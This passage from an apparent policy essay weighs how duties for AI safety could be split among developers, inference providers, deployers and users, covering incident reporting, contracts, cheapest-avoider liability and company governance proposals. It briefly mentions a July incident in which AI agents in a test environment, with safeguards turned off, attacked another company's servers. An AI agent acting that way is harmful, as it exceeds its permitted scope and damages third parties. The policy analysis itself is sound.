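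This addresses the patient's problem directly, but the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, and it exempts free software supplied outside a business.

### Shared reporting and better contracts

Aviation has a reporting system that could be a model for reporting near misses in AI. Since 1976 NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports from pilots and others on behalf of the US aviation regulator. People are more willing to report to NASA because it does not punish them, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons.

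AI companies could report failed safeguards to a body like those that collect safety reports in aviation. It might notice, for example, that two developers had bought a test environment from the same careless supplier. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share some information on threats and weaknesses. But anonymity would be harder than in aviation, because there are so few leading developers that an expert could often guess which one had sent a report. The system would also need a separate channel for warning victims immediately.

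Under a contract, a supplier can share information that it can't put in a public report, such as a model's weaknesses in one hospital's software. A useful contract would require the supplier to give notice before changing a model, keep the old version available for a while, and pass on reports of serious faults. OpenAI says its partners can use identity checks, agreed limits on testing, logs and human oversight when they do security work with its most capable cyber models. The partner keeps control of the model and doesn't hand it to the client.

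Such contract terms work best between companies with similar bargaining power. Hopkins and colleagues found that a small clinic can't negotiate with a large developer. A regulator might therefore have to set minimum terms. A contract also doesn't bind the author of a free add-on who has never heard of the clinic.

### A duty for each party

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed that governments require these groups to secure the systems they control: developers of the most advanced models, inference providers (companies that host and run models for others), deployers and users. OpenAI also wants governments to give defenders access to advanced AI and to help pay for neglected work such as software maintenance and recovery from attacks.

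For open-weight models, the most useful part of OpenAI's list is that it includes inference providers. A company that runs such a model on its servers can add filters and account monitoring that the developer can't impose. People could still run the model on their own computers, but the largest models need expensive equipment, which many customers will rent rather than buy. The list does not mention data providers, which are well placed to catch poisoned documents.

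Dividing responsibility by "the systems they control" is sensible, though the line can be hard to draw. In the July incident, OpenAI controlled the test environment and Hugging Face controlled the servers that the agents attacked. Under such a rule, both might have failed their duty, although only OpenAI had turned off safeguards and could stop the agents. The proposal would need a way to weigh each failure, or a developer could blame its victim's weak security.

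OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing responsibility more widely after an incident of its own. In an open letter that Google and Anthropic also backed, it calls on all organisations to reduce cyber risks now. CPO Magazine comments that better safeguards and monitoring by developers and their testing partners could have contained all of the incidents so far. That is a fair criticism of using these incidents to justify new duties for users, but it is less persuasive about future attacks, because no developer will be monitoring criminals who use an open-weight model.

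### Liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Legislators could instead let companies choose their own safeguards and make one of them pay if harm occurs. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

| Fault | Expected yearly loss across 1,000 deployers | Cost if the developer prevents it | Cost if every deployer prevents it |
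|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents medical facts | $4 million | $500,000 | $3 million |
| The chatbot misstates each company's refund policy | $4 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The developer should pay for the first fault, because one correction protects all 1,000 deployers at a sixth of the cost. To fix the second, the developer would have to study 1,000 refund policies, which would cost more than the losses. Each deployer already knows its own policy and can test the chatbot for $1,000. The tribunal decision that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's advice fits this reasoning.

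Courts often can't tell who could have prevented a harm without the companies' records, so liability based on that question depends on duties to keep logs and disclose them. Such liability also gives a company little incentive to prevent damage it could never pay for. A start-up with $1 million loses no more from a $1 billion disaster than from a $1 million accident. For the most severe harms, governments would have to require insurance or set safety rules in advance.

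Injured people may also find it easier to sue a shared supplier than many deployers. Derek Mobley says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday, which supplied the employers' screening software, for discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, suppliers will have a stronger reason to test for bias instead of leaving it to employers.

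### Concentrating duties or spreading them

The practical case for concentrating duties on developers is that there are few of them and they have money and expertise. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023, according to figures that Williams and colleagues collected. A regulator could inspect OpenAI closely, but not all 18,000 customers. Gardhouse and colleagues add that some safeguards, such as preventing the model from repeating sensitive training data, are more reliable in the model than in thousands of separate products.

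Most of the large developers' own proposals also focus on what developers should do before release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them.

| Company | Government's role before a release | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test a model and block it | Randomly assigned outside assessors |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre would test models, with no stated position on blocking them | Independent audits and incident reports |
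| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator would license models and the data centres that train them | Cloud companies would have to know their customers |
| Meta | No review before release, but access to partly trained models | Cooperation with the police on security incidents |

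Only Microsoft's plan gives infrastructure providers a large role of their own. The companies disagree most about whether a government should be able to stop a release. This matters more to the public than whether audits happen every year, because a duty to test does little good if developers can still release models that fail.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue for spreading duties because a law that puts them all on one party makes that party answer for things it can't know or control. They would keep the regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, as the main responsible party. Developers and others would share responsibility according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. This would suit a bank, which is well staffed and has its own regulator, better than a school that has bought a chatbot.

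*AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* (Tarre, 2026) reports that many security specialists also see the main weaknesses in how organisations deploy and control AI. An Nvidia-led alliance that favours open models prompted the article. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, so it benefits if attention moves from the model to how it is deployed. The technical point still holds for a system with access to payroll or patient records, where restricting what the AI can do may matter more than how it was trained.

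Concentrating duties on developers can also lead them to forbid useful work along with dangerous work. Small developers might be unable to afford to comply, which would leave more of the market to the few suppliers that many organisations already depend on.

Spreading duties across several parties doesn't automatically create independent layers of protection. Suppose the law requires 1,000 deployers to assess a model, and all of them copy the developer's test results. If the developer missed a danger, they all miss it too. Each party may also check less carefully because others are checking, like a nurse who relies on the pharmacist to catch errors. A second duty adds protection only if the second party uses information of its own, as a hospital does when it tests a dictation system on its own doctors' voices.

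Most of this dispute is about particular tasks, like the experts' disagreement in the survey. Whoever takes on each task, developers should have to pass on what they learn, because deployers can't reasonably be held responsible for how they use a system until they have that information and a way to act on it. Europe's postponement means that developers' duties in effect come first, and system providers have until December 2027 to find out whether the documents they now receive from developers are good enough to work with.
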